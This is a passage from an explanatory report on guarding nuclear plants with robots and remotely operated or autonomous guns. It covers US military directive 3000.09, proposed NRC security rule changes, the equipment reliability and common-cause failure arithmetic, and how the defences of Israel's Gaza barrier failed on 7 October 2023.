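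Both accounts could be right. The prototype may have had an automatic mode that the army left out or switched off for the trial. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, made a similar change to its own gun, the Super aEgis II. An engineer there told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, and that the company added safeguards because its customers were afraid of mistakes. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to shoot.

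If only a software setting determines whether a sentry gun needs human approval to fire, nobody can tell from the outside which mode it is in, and the owner can change it quickly. Anyone relying on that approval would have to check the software, who can alter it, and what the gun does when it loses its link to the operator.

Intent is also much easier for a machine to judge at the border than at a reactor. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to walk across the demilitarised zone, although defectors and soldiers from the sentry's own side do cross. At a power plant, hundreds of workers, contractors and drivers come and go every day. Even a long and successful record in Korea would therefore be weak evidence that an automated sentry could safely guard a plant gate.

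### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. A week later the US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including less testing and less room for commanders to use their own judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September. By the end of that month the department had not published a new version, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper report based on the Washington Post. The January 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide.

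That text does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a requirement that depends heavily on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The review process is stricter. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The 2012 edition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. According to the legal publication Lawfare, some leaders in the department treated the review as a barrier to developing such weapons at all, and the 2023 update was meant to correct that impression.

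Several uses are exempt from the senior review. A gun with no autonomous mode is exempt, which should cover one that a person always aims and fires. Autonomous weapons that defend "installations with personnel" against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets. Materiel means equipment, such as an incoming rocket or drone, not people. The weapon can be somewhere else, as long as the installation it defends has people in it.

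An automated sentry that chooses people as targets needs the senior review even on a crowded base. At a site with no staff, even an automatic gun that shoots only at drones needs it. Oddly, the same kind of gun would be exempt if it were protecting an unmanned vehicle on a military operation, which the directive exempts separately. The exemption for installations sets no minimum number of people, so it is unclear whether one visiting technician would be enough.

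The paragraph gives no reason for requiring people to be present. A plausible reason is that saving lives justifies a faster and riskier reaction than saving an empty building does. That reasoning fits a radar station or a supply dump better than a reactor, where sabotage could harm people well beyond the fence. Officials could still approve an automated sentry for an unstaffed reactor after the review if they found the evidence good enough. The army could also avoid the review by using remotely operated guns, but those don't work when the link is lost, which may be more of a worry at a remote site.

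A remotely operated gun must go through senior review if an autonomous mode is added, because the directive treats the modified gun as a new autonomous weapon. At least on paper, this closes the loophole illustrated by the Korean sentries.

The directive binds only the Defense Department. It would apply to soldiers guarding a microreactor on an army base, but not to the Energy Department's guards at Y-12 or to a private company's guards. It doesn't cover unarmed patrol robots either.

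Military practice may be moving towards less human approval. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an unpublished targeting manual from April 2026 describes a future shift from humans starting each action to AI starting it while a human monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The manual is about choosing targets in war, but soldiers who guard bases could end up with equipment that works the same way.

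### What lets private guards hold such weapons

U.S. law has largely barred private owners, including companies, from acquiring newly made machine guns since 1986, and many states have their own limits. Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, lets the NRC override these limits for guards at certain nuclear sites if the guards pass firearms background checks. The NRC put this into effect in 2023 with a rule that covers power reactors. Guards at Energy Department sites such as Y-12 get their authority from a different part of the same act.

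The NRC had planned to extend the rule to more places that store or transport used fuel. It dropped the plan in February 2026 because no further groups of licence holders had expressed interest, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Being Discontinued by the NRC* (2026). The NRC can still grant the authority to a new kind of site through an order or a licence condition. That could matter for unusual small reactors if they fall outside the existing rule.

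Section 161A covers which guns the guards may have. It does not make them police officers or give them any special right to kill trespassers, which makes remote operation legally awkward. A guard at a post who shoots an armed attacker can often claim self-defence, but an operator in a protected room a mile away is in no danger and would usually have to argue that the shot protected someone else. At an unstaffed site, the only other people to protect may be those whom a release of radioactivity would harm. A company would want legal advice on that argument before installing the gun.

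### The case for and against arming site robots

The strongest argument for remotely operated guns is that guards are less likely to die, because they operate the guns from a distance. Byrum lists better survival for security forces as one of the goals of the reactor programme. Remote operation may also be safer for the people on camera. A guard who fears for their life has to decide immediately whether to shoot, while an operator at a screen can wait a few more seconds to see whether someone is holding a rifle or a tripod.

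A remotely operated gun may also be steadier than one held by a guard. A powered mount doesn't tire or flinch, its camera can zoom in, and software can correct for distance. However, the public documents on Y-12 and the reactor programme offer engineering arguments for this but don't compare hit rates for guards and mounted guns under the same conditions.

Machines also stay at their posts. In another simulation, Christian and colleagues let guards take unannounced toilet breaks with nobody to relieve them, and the guards were not ready in 39 of 560 attacks (7 percent). The operator of a remote gun still needs breaks. One relief operator could cover several guns more easily than several guard posts, but one person's absence could then leave several guns unmanned.

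The operator of a remotely controlled gun sees only what the camera shows and can't walk over to question a trespasser, as a guard at the fence can. Misidentification endangers the site's own staff as well. The gun is also a permanent weapon inside the fence, which an insider or a hacker might turn on the people it was meant to protect.

Mobile armed robots are harder to justify than fixed guns. Engineers can limit a fixed gun's field of fire to exclude staff entrances and fuel stores. A mobile robot's field of fire changes as it moves, and somebody could tip the robot over or steal it.

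*Spot to Robocop*, by the Nuclear Free Local Authorities, a group of British and Irish councils, welcomes robots for dangerous clean-up work but objects to armed robot guards, which no one has yet proposed. In 2024 the British government told the Civil Nuclear Constabulary to start protecting gas plants as well, from April 2025. The councils fear that this could leave too few officers at nuclear sites, that robots might fill the gaps, and that the robots might eventually be armed and free to fire on trespassers, protesters and drones. They point out that a Spot robot had just spent 35 days inspecting a British fusion research site by itself, while the US military was testing a similar four-legged robot with an AI-enabled gun turret in Saudi Arabia.

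The prediction is speculative, and the Nuclear Free Local Authorities themselves call the idea unlikely. Neither example shows that a British nuclear site plans to arm a robot, and inspecting equipment is a very different job from deciding whom to shoot. The group's point about protesters is more convincing. Some protesters climb the fences of nuclear sites with no intention of hurting anyone. A machine that treats crossing the fence as proof of an attack would mistake them for attackers and could kill them.

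Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) makes a related argument against autonomous weapons in war, warning of unlawful killings, biased software and a loss of accountability when nobody has chosen the target. The US government disagrees. It argued in a November 2026 paper that weapons with autonomous functions, used properly, can put civilians at less risk than weapons without them, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). This may be true of a missile that steers away from a school, but it is less obviously true of a gun at a gate, where the hard part is working out who someone is and what they want, and where accurate aim makes a mistake more harmful.

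The accountability argument applies much less to a gun that a person aims and fires, because there is an operator to question afterwards. Someone could therefore support the guns at Y-12 and still oppose an automated sentry at the same fence. The councils object to robots that decide for themselves, and the exemptions in Directive 3000.09 make a similar distinction.

A treaty is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the US, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The delegates agreed to spend two more years on proposals that may be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The talks are also mainly about war, so national law and the regulator that licenses the site will mostly determine whether a company or a police force may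 arm a robot at a civilian reactor.

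## Replacing guards at nuclear plants

Plant owners are interested in robots first of all to save on wages. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 guards working 40 hours each, so ten posts need at least 42 guards. If leave, illness and training take up six weeks of each guard's year, a post needs nearly 4.8 guards, slightly more than the 4 to 4.7 that Sandia assumes for small reactors.

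Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory estimate that physical security takes up about 10 percent of a plant's operating and maintenance budget, which a large plant can afford. At the $150,000 a year that Jacobs gives for a guard, the 42 guards needed to staff ten posts cost $6.3 million a year. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time, that adds about 80 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 5-megawatt microreactor running at the same rate, it adds $160, far more than electricity usually sells for on the American wholesale market. Even the four responders in Sandia's example would add about $64. A remote base that now burns diesel might accept that price, but few other customers would.

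Robots reduce this cost only when they let an owner remove a whole post. If a robot takes over three hours of a guard's nightly patrol, but the guard must still be there in case of an attack, the wage bill stays the same. A robot with its own full-time operator also saves nothing, since it removes one post and creates another. Robots save money when one operator can look after several of them, or when the job that a robot takes over was a guard's only job.

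### The minimum of ten armed responders

US rules limit the savings because a power reactor site must have at least ten armed responders, however good its machines are. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed removing this minimum, so that each plant would determine its own and write it into its security plan. The proposal follows a May 2025 presidential order to cut "unnecessary burdens" in the agency's security rules and concentrate on credible risks.

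Dropping the minimum of ten responders would not by itself let a plant dismiss anyone. The plant would still have to detect, stop and defeat the attackers in the design basis threat, so one that needs twenty responders to do this would have to keep all twenty. The change matters most at plants that fewer than ten responders could defend, which are probably new, small reactors with few targets and strong walls around them. Existing plants could also keep their present arrangements.

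The NRC estimates that the package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The range reflects only the rate used to discount future savings, which is 7 percent a year for the lower figure and 3 percent for the higher. Spread evenly, the savings come to $45.2 million or $51.8 million a year, and nearly all of them go to the industry. Guards account for only part of the total, because the package also changes drug testing, record-keeping and the storage of used fuel.

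These sums are small for the whole country. At $150,000 each, $45.2 million would pay for about 300 guards, enough to fill 72 round-the-clock posts. The US has roughly 55 nuclear power plants, so that is little more than one post per plant. Either the NRC does not expect most plants to make deep cuts, or it expects them to spend nearly as much on whatever replaces the guards.

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disagrees. He thinks the aim is clearly to let owners slash spending on security staff. The NRC's estimate is some evidence that cuts across the industry won't be large, but it doesn't bind owners, who could cut more.

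The proposal does not appear to be final yet. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed 23 November 2026 as the date for the final rule. By 1 September the date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The agency has since finished a separate rule on reusing data from government reactor projects, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

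If the security rule comes out on 12 January with the timetable the NRC proposed, it will take effect on 11 February, and plants will have until 11 July to comply. Until it takes effect, the minimum is still ten.

### What the proposal would let a robot do

The proposed version of Section 73.55, the main rule on guarding power reactors, refers to "technology" and "personnel" but does not mention robots. How far this wording allows the use of robots depends on the job.

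| Job | What the proposed section 73.55 requires | Room for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting intruders at the perimeter | Equipment that detects attempted and actual entry, with live and recorded video | Yes, as one more sensor |
| Checking outdoor areas inside the fence | Periodic checks, by no particular method | Yes |
| Searching people and vehicles | "Technology or personnel" | Some |
| Watching the alarms | A trained operator at all times in each of two on-site stations | No |
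| Escorting vehicles with hazardous loads | An armed member of the security organisation | No |
| Directing the guards | A person on site at all times, or a technological alternative | The person could work elsewhere |
| Fighting off attackers | Trained and equipped personnel, or "alternative means" with a technical justification | Unclear |

The NRC is most open to using machines for detection. It argues that modern sensors see further and more reliably than a person can in dim light, so it would no longer prescribe a lighting level. It would also stop requiring clear zones beside the perimeter barrier, which would remove one of the obstacles Horowitz listed for a perimeter built around Deliberate Motion Analytics, Sandia's program for filtering alarms by movement. These changes would help patrol robots less, because the lighting and clear-zone requirements weren't keeping them out of plants.

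The proposal would impose obligations on plants that rely on a machine, which would reduce the savings. A plant would have to keep the equipment reliable and available at all times, and test how it works with everything else, including under cyberattack. If the equipment broke down, the plant would need a compensatory measure, a temporary substitute that protects the site equally well. Somebody would therefore have to be ready to walk the robot's route during repairs. One person could cover several robots, provided they did not all fail at once.

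Even if robots did all the patrolling, a plant would still need two alarm operators and one person in charge on duty. Filling those three posts would take 13 employees, not counting responders. If the person in charge worked off site, the two alarm posts would still take nine. For the 5-megawatt reactor in the earlier example, nine employees at $150,000 each would add about $34 to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

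The "alternative means" clause is the hardest part to interpret. The NRC explains it only as a way to rely on police or other off-site forces. An owner might argue that it also covers a remotely operated gun, but might not need the clause if a qualified responder fired the gun from inside the protected area, where responders must normally stay. An automated sentry that fired without human approval would be much harder to fit within the rules, because they ordinarily require personnel who can stop and defeat attackers. The NRC would have to settle this in its guidance or when a plant applied.

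### Reactors that may need no armed guards

For a small reactor, the biggest saving in the proposal could come from an exemption that has nothing to do with robots. It depends on "target sets", the combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to knock out to cause a serious release of radioactivity. A target set counts as achievable if it meets three conditions:

- The attackers in the design basis threat could destroy or disable it.
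- Staff could not repair the situation in time once the attackers no longer stood in their way.
- Its loss would irreversibly lead to radiation doses above a set limit.

A plant with no achievable target sets could be exempt from nearly all of section 73.55, including the requirements for alarm stations and armed responders. It would have to show that it had none without relying on anything active, such as alarms, guards or an operator who closes a valve. If it had to rely on some of these, it would need a security programme that ensured they worked during an attack. A plant that did have achievable target sets would need the full programme.

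The exemption favors designs in which the fuel stays intact and cool without anyone intervening. An owner who qualified might still buy a patrol robot to keep out thieves and vandals, but the reactor's safety would not depend on it. This use is much easier to justify than replacing a responder with a robot.

The plant would still need cybersecurity and protection for its fuel. Some small reactors use uranium enriched well above the level in ordinary power plants, which would be more useful for building a weapon. The proposal would tighten the rules against theft of such fuel, which the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the one bright spot. A microreactor could therefore be exempt from the sabotage rules but still need a way to detect and stop thieves.

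The dose limit is the most disputed part of the proposal. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of used fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent releases above the dose limits that the NRC already uses to judge reactor designs and sites. For the older licensing routes, the main limit is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over two hours at the edge of the zone around the reactor that the owner controls, which is five times what an American nuclear worker may receive in a year.

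Lyman (2026) objects in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the NRC counting it as sabotage, because radiation doses outside the plant would be too low. The NRC answers that some new designs have no conventional core, so a rule about core damage does not fit them, and that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage.

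The NRC's answer is convincing for new designs but not for existing plants, which have conventional cores and could choose the looser objective. The agency itself seems unsure of the benefit. It asked the public whether the change would help future plants at all, since they can already use another flexible rule.

That other rule belongs to Part 53, a new and voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors that the NRC published on 30 March 2026. Part 53 has graded security requirements, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. A separate section, 73.100, sets the objective and criteria for guarding Part 53 plants. Risk assessment is central to security planning under Part 53, while it mostly supplements the older licensing routes (Campbell, 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024)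 had already proposed performance-based alternatives for advanced reactors. The June 2026 proposal would let new applicants on the older routes choose section 73.100 as well.

The NRC has also proposed Part 57, a faster licensing route for microreactors. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a qualifying reactor would have to limit the dose at the site boundary to 1 rem in an accident and contain no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material. The NRC also asked for comments on running such reactors remotely or autonomously. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 26 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

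A reactor that passes the accident test might still need guards, because an applicant may leave out physically unrealistic accidents, but a saboteur might deliberately cause something that would hardly ever happen by chance. A remotely run reactor would also have fewer people nearby to free a stuck robot or take over its patrol.

After a reactor closes, its used fuel often stays on site in heavy sealed casks, with no reactor left to attack. The June proposal would let the owners of such stores switch to lighter rules that don't require them to defend against the design basis threat. A store with a few guards, little daily traffic and casks that are slow to move might suit a patrol robot better than a working plant would.

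### Relying on police

The other way to cut responders is to rely on police or another off-site armed force, which the proposal would let a plant do partly or entirely. The plant would need the Commission's approval beforehand only if it relied on them entirely. The proposal does not set a minimum number of responders who must stay on site, so a plant could in principle keep two and count on the county police for the rest. It would still have to show that the arrangement could defeat the design basis threat.

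Sandia studied off-site response for small reactors and found that it could meet the protection goal but saved no money, because delaying attackers until help arrived required costly barriers. In the earlier example of a force 40 minutes away, the plant would need walls and doors that delayed attackers for at least another 32 minutes. Cutting four responder positions staffed around the clock would save about $2.5 million a year at $150,000 per guard. If the barriers cost $25 million, they would take ten years to pay for themselves, not counting upkeep or interest.

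Sandia's later perimeter design, built around Deliberate Motion Analytics, reduces a different cost, that of the perimeter itself. This leaves more money for barriers, but the cheaper perimeter does not slow intruders down. The design may also give earlier alarms, which help mainly at sites surrounded by open land.

Remotely operated guns might provide some of the missing delay, since attackers lose time when they come under fire. Thick walls, a few such guns and an off-site force are probably the most plausible low-staff design for a reactor that still has achievable targets. The plant would need operators on site or a very dependable link to operators elsewhere. No public study has shown that this combination would cost less than guards.

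Police must defeat the attackers as well as arrive in time. In the earlier worked example, the site's effectiveness was 0.72. If expensive barriers gave police the same 0.9 chance of interrupting an attack, but police had only a 0.5 chance of winning, effectiveness would fall to 0.45. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that local officers may arrive late because of other emergencies, and that they lack the training and resources to fight a modern terrorist attack.

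The NRC has anticipated some of the problems with relying on police. An owner who did so would have to delay attackers long enough for police to arrive, offer them regular training, and plan for times when they were unavailable. The response would need several layers, so that a single failure did not leave the plant undefended. The owner would also have to include police in its performance evaluations, but the training and qualification rules for a plant's own guards would not apply to them.

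Relying on police is a weakness because a plant owner cannot give them orders. A sheriff who signs an agreement one year may have half as many deputies the next. The proposal requires current agreements with police, including estimated response times, only "to the extent practicable". An owner can plan for a robot's maintenance or a guard's sick leave, but has much less control over whether the nearest officers are busy with a road accident.

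British nuclear plants rely on police from the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which trains its officers for this work, rather than on whichever patrol car is nearest. Even a specialised force can have competing duties, though, since the government has told the Constabulary to protect gas plants as well. An American state could set up a similar force for several small reactors, but that would only move the salaries to another budget.

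### Who runs the mock attacks

The NRC proposes performance-based rules that would let plant owners choose their own mix of guards, barriers and machines. Force-on-force exercises would then be the main practical check on whether the mix works, and the NRC is handing those exercises over to the owners at the same time.

Critics worry because guards often failed the earliest tests. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 nuclear plants then operating. At 27 of them, or 47 percent, guards failed to stop mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, according to Lyman. The owners had known the tests were coming and had strengthened their defences. The NRC ended the programme that summer after the industry pressed it to do so. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, objected formally, and the NRC revived them after staff took the dispute to the press.

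The owners and their lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, then proposed running the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik called this a rubber stamp for whatever the industry thought it could afford. The NRC was about to adopt the plan when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to run the exercises every three years. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. That is a large improvement, though stronger defences, better training and changes to the tests may all have contributed.

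In April 2026 the commissioners approved an arrangement much like the one Orrik had opposed, with NRC-led exercises ending by 2028. The agency's staff had recommended a revised programme with two exercises, according to the American Nuclear Society. Lyman says the commissioners chose an option the staff had not offered, and he calls the change legally dubious because of the 2005 law.

The NRC (2026) replies that it will still review and approve the attack scenarios. It argues that using the plants' own resources will help produce better scenarios, and that owners will be able to fit the exercises into their normal security work. This argument has some merit, since plant staff know the layout better than visiting inspectors do.

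Approving a scenario controls what the mock attackers set out to do, but not how hard they try or how quickly they adapt when something goes wrong. In the original tests, the NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios, with help from special forces contractors. An owner who leads the exercise has a financial interest in seeing the attackers lose. The NRC could reduce that conflict by requiring an independent attack team and having its own observers judge the result.

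The owner's conflict of interest would be greater at a plant that had replaced guards with robots, because a failed exercise would also show that the owner had made a bad purchase. Even an honest exercise wouldn't show how the robots perform in fog or snow if it were held on a clear, dry afternoon. If NRC staff approve the scenarios, they need to know enough about robots to ask for tests with bad weather, flat batteries and a lost communications link.

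The June proposal would also reduce how often guards practise. The NRC would require two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, though each plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC justifies the reductions by the good record of existing plants, and it asked the public whether new reactors without such a record should be allowed the same reductions. A plant that replaced half its guards with robots would raise a similar problem, because it would have earned its record with a different defence.

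In the NRC's (2026) announcement of the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised to enable innovation "without compromising security". Flexible rules can do that if the regulator has the time and expertise to examine each plant's plan. Judging whether six responders and a set of machines are as good as ten responders takes much more expertise than checking that a plant has ten. Lyman reports that the agency has cut the resources for some routine security inspections by more than half, moved some of the work to inspectors without specialist training, and closed the security office it set up after the 2001 attacks. One of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop.

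## Breakdowns and attacks that disable many machines at once

Robots break down, and a plant that has swapped guards for robots needs to know how often it will be without them. Engineers measure this as availability, the share of the time that a machine works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that fails every 500 operating hours and takes 8 hours to repair is available 98.4 percent of the time. If each repair takes 72 hours, availability falls to 87.4 percent. The robot is then out of action for 46 days a year instead of 6, even though it still runs for 500 hours between failures. To make up for the slower repairs, it would have to run for 4,500 hours between failures, nine times as long.

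Repair time runs from when the robot stops until it is patrolling again, including the wait for a technician and spare parts. At an isolated site, most of that time may be spent waiting, even when the fault is as simple as the stuck wheel at Anniston. Isolation therefore makes guard robots less available at the sites where high staffing costs make them most attractive.

The cheapest remedy is probably to store common parts on site and train someone who already works there to fit them. A second robot would also help. If each robot is out of action 12.6 percent of the time and their breakdowns are unrelated, both are out at once 1.6 percent of the time. That is about the same downtime as one robot with 8-hour repairs, but two robots cost twice as much.

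Bad weather can also make working machines useless. Israel watched its border with Gaza partly from seven camera balloons, and a former operator, Rotem Horowitz, told PBS's *Failure at the Fence* that they worked well only in perfect conditions. When Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, three of the seven were already out of service and needed maintenance. Their cameras were an old model that is no longer made.

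Ynet reported that power cuts had also disabled the security cameras at Nahal Oz, a village near the border, that same morning. The Defence Ministry did not fund the cameras, so money for a backup generator would have had to come from elsewhere. Radiation can also damage cameras and computer chips, but a robot patrolling outdoors at a normally running reactor would receive very little. Radiation would matter more after an accident, when the site might most want to send a machine instead of a person.

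### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation for two robots assumed that their breakdowns were unrelated. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly independent protections at once. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called beta (β), comes from causes that disable every channel. A channel is one complete means of doing a job, such as a camera with its power supply and data link. If each channel fails with probability p, then for two channels

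chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that both channels fail from a shared cause, and the second is the probability that they fail together by coincidence. Suppose each channel fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, both fail together about 1 time in 930 (0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108). The table shows the effect of different improvements.

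| Design | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, each failing 1 time in 100 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same two channels | 10 percent | About 1 in 930 |
| Three such channels | 10 percent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two such channels, better separated | 1 percent | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Two better channels, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 10 percent | About 1 in 9,900 |

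Adding a third channel barely helps, because the shared cause disables it along with the other two. Separating the existing channels or buying more reliable ones would help more.

Shared causes of failure also affect how many people a site must keep in reserve. Suppose a site has six robots, each out of action 12.6 percent of the time, and one spare guard to walk a broken robot's route. If the robots break down independently, one spare guard is enough about 83 percent of the time. If a faulty software update stops all six, the site needs six guards at once. Updating one robot and watching it for a week before updating the rest would reduce that risk at little cost.

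Besides software, the usual causes of many machines failing at once are shared radio links, power supplies and control rooms. In August 2025 a worldwide outage of the satellite internet service Starlink cut the connection to two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats, leaving them drifting off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026). Navy documents recorded several other test disruptions linked to Starlink.

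A Starlink outage the month before had lasted about two and a half hours. The company blamed software that ran its core network, according to Forrester's *What The Starlink Outage Reveals About Satellite Dependability*. Starlink has thousands of satellites, so losing one hardly matters, but the extra satellites didn't help when the software they all relied on failed. A site that gave each robot its own Starlink terminal would still lose all those connections at once in such an outage.

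Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures or from checklists of how well a design separates its channels. Either way, beta measures accidental failures. An attacker can look for the shared part and target it, so a low beta gives little assurance of security if that part is easy to reach.

### What the Gaza barrier was for

The barrier between Israel and Gaza is the clearest example of protections failing together under attack. On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian armed group Hamas broke through it, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The barrier relied on much the same equipment that vendors now offer to nuclear sites, including remotely operated guns, although no reactor's guards would have to defeat a force that large.

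Israel completed a billion-dollar upgrade of the barrier in 2021. It had a fence about 6 metres high, an underground wall to block tunnels, towers with cameras and radar, and a machine gun on a tower every few hundred metres. When a sensor detected someone, a soldier in a control room looked through the cameras and decided whether to fire. Horowitz told PBS that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they acted, and that they usually fired near people who approached the fence, to scare them away.

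Most of the money was spent on the underground part of the barrier. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, reports that the fence above ground cost 122 million shekels, about 2 percent of an estimated 5 billion. One unnamed officer told N12 that the fence could delay attackers for only 15 minutes. Another said that the barrier's two patrol robots ran only when journalists visited. The Defence Ministry replied that the fence met its requirements, which covered infiltration but not a mass breach with explosives.

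The military's own inquiries also found that the fence was meant to handle riots and to delay or disrupt small raids, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the regional command's worst case was about 70 attackers crossing at two places. In Goldenberg's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* (2025), however, a military official said that planners had imagined an invasion from up to eight points.

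About 5,000 attackers entered Israel by more than 60 routes. Israel had planned its defenses against about one seventieth of that number. In nuclear security, the attack that defenses are planned to stop is called the design basis threat.

### How the defences failed together

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. with a barrage of rockets that sent many soldiers into shelters. Drones dropped explosives on cameras, gun towers and communications masts while thousands of fighters crossed the fence. *Iron Swords* (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025), a study for the French research institute Ifri, reports that drones destroyed 37 of the 40 relay masts in the border's command network, and that most of the remote guns were lost too. The figure for the masts comes from an interview with one Israeli general. The military needed more than a month to restore the network.

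An Israeli press investigation relayed by The Electronic Intifada (2024), a pro-Palestinian website, put the loss lower, at 40 percent of communication sites around Gaza. The two figures may measure different things, since one covers a single network and the other covers towers and antennas generally. PBS verified videos of attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell how badly the towers were damaged. Another video shows a gun tower firing at attackers near the village of Kissufim, so at least one gun worked for a while.

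Whatever the exact numbers, each loss made the others worse. A remote gun stops working if it loses its camera, its data link or its operator. Guns that share a link can all fail together, so a long row of them may provide less backup than it appears to.

Dany Tirza, a former head of the military's fence administration, told PBS that the area's whole command system depended on one control system, which the attackers cut. Helicopters then arrived but could not fire, because nobody on the ground could tell the crews where the two sides' forces were. Some commanders resorted to Google Maps and civilian communications, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *First Israeli report into Oct 7 published*.

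The people watching the cameras were also close to the fence. One group worked at the Nahal Oz army base, less than a kilometre from the border. Attackers set fire to the command post there, and most of the 22 soldiers sheltering in it and the next room died. A control room farther away would have needed a longer data link, but a single attack would have been less likely to both disable the cameras and kill the people watching them.

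At first, however, the defenders could still see the attackers. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, which describes the military's inquiry into the fall of the base, reports that a lookout spotted the first attackers at 6:31, before they breached the fence. At 6:38 another lookout reported a large group about a kilometre away. She and her colleagues tried to call for mortar fire from the neighbouring Paga outpost, but communication problems and fighting there prevented it. Four minutes later their commander gave all the forces a full account of where the attackers were, and the brigade sent its reserves.

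At Nahal Oz, detection worked during the minutes when it could have helped most. The Defence Ministry also says the barrier's sensors gave early warning. The base could not delay the attackers long enough or respond strongly enough to use that warning.

### How few troops stood behind the fence

Only 767 soldiers were guarding the 59-kilometre border that morning, or 13 per kilometre, according to security sources cited in Middle East Eye's *Israeli army concludes Hamas defeated it on 7 October*. Attackers outnumbered them by more than six to one. The Nahal Oz base had 162 soldiers, about half its weekday number, because the military let many go home at weekends. Only 81 of them were combat soldiers, and one sentry guarded the gate. About 250 attackers were inside the base at the peak, and 53 soldiers died.

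The troops had not practised for such an attack either. A September 2026 inquiry into the loss of the Paga outpost found that they had prepared mainly for disturbances at the fence, according to Ynet's *IDF probe*.

Férey and Néron-Bancel write that the first large units deployed in the south at 10:30, four hours after the attack began. If the fence could delay attackers for only 15 minutes, reinforcements that large could not have arrived in time, even with every camera working. The force already at the border had to defeat the attackers alone or hold out for hours.

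The Israeli military found that on October 7 the border had one more company than its standard required, according to Israel Hayom's *Inside Oct. 7's fateful hours* (2025). But the standard was far too low. A nuclear plant could make the same mistake by filling every post in a security plan that assumes its machines will work.

### Technology, intelligence or staffing

Two weeks after the attack, Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, argued that Israel had relied too much on technology, but that the cameras and sensors had worked as designed. Carchidi blamed planners for cutting troops, leaving the system without enough backups and misjudging what it could do. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* is much harsher about the barrier, calling it a "flimsy vanity project", but also blames years of poor training, political interference and neglected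 equipment.

The two accounts are more alike than they seem, since missing backups are a problem in both. Whether this counts as a failure of technology depends on whether one judges each camera or the whole network, and a site owner should judge the network. The number of separate links and control systems is an engineering decision, and a network that an attacker can shut down by disabling one system is badly engineered even if every camera meets its specification.

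The case for blaming intelligence is stronger. Israeli military intelligence obtained Hamas's "Jericho Wall" attack plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* reports that an expert committee appointed by the military chief later found that units already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" but that the military did not raise its readiness. With a day's warning, commanders could have brought in thousands of soldiers, and the broken cameras would have mattered much less.

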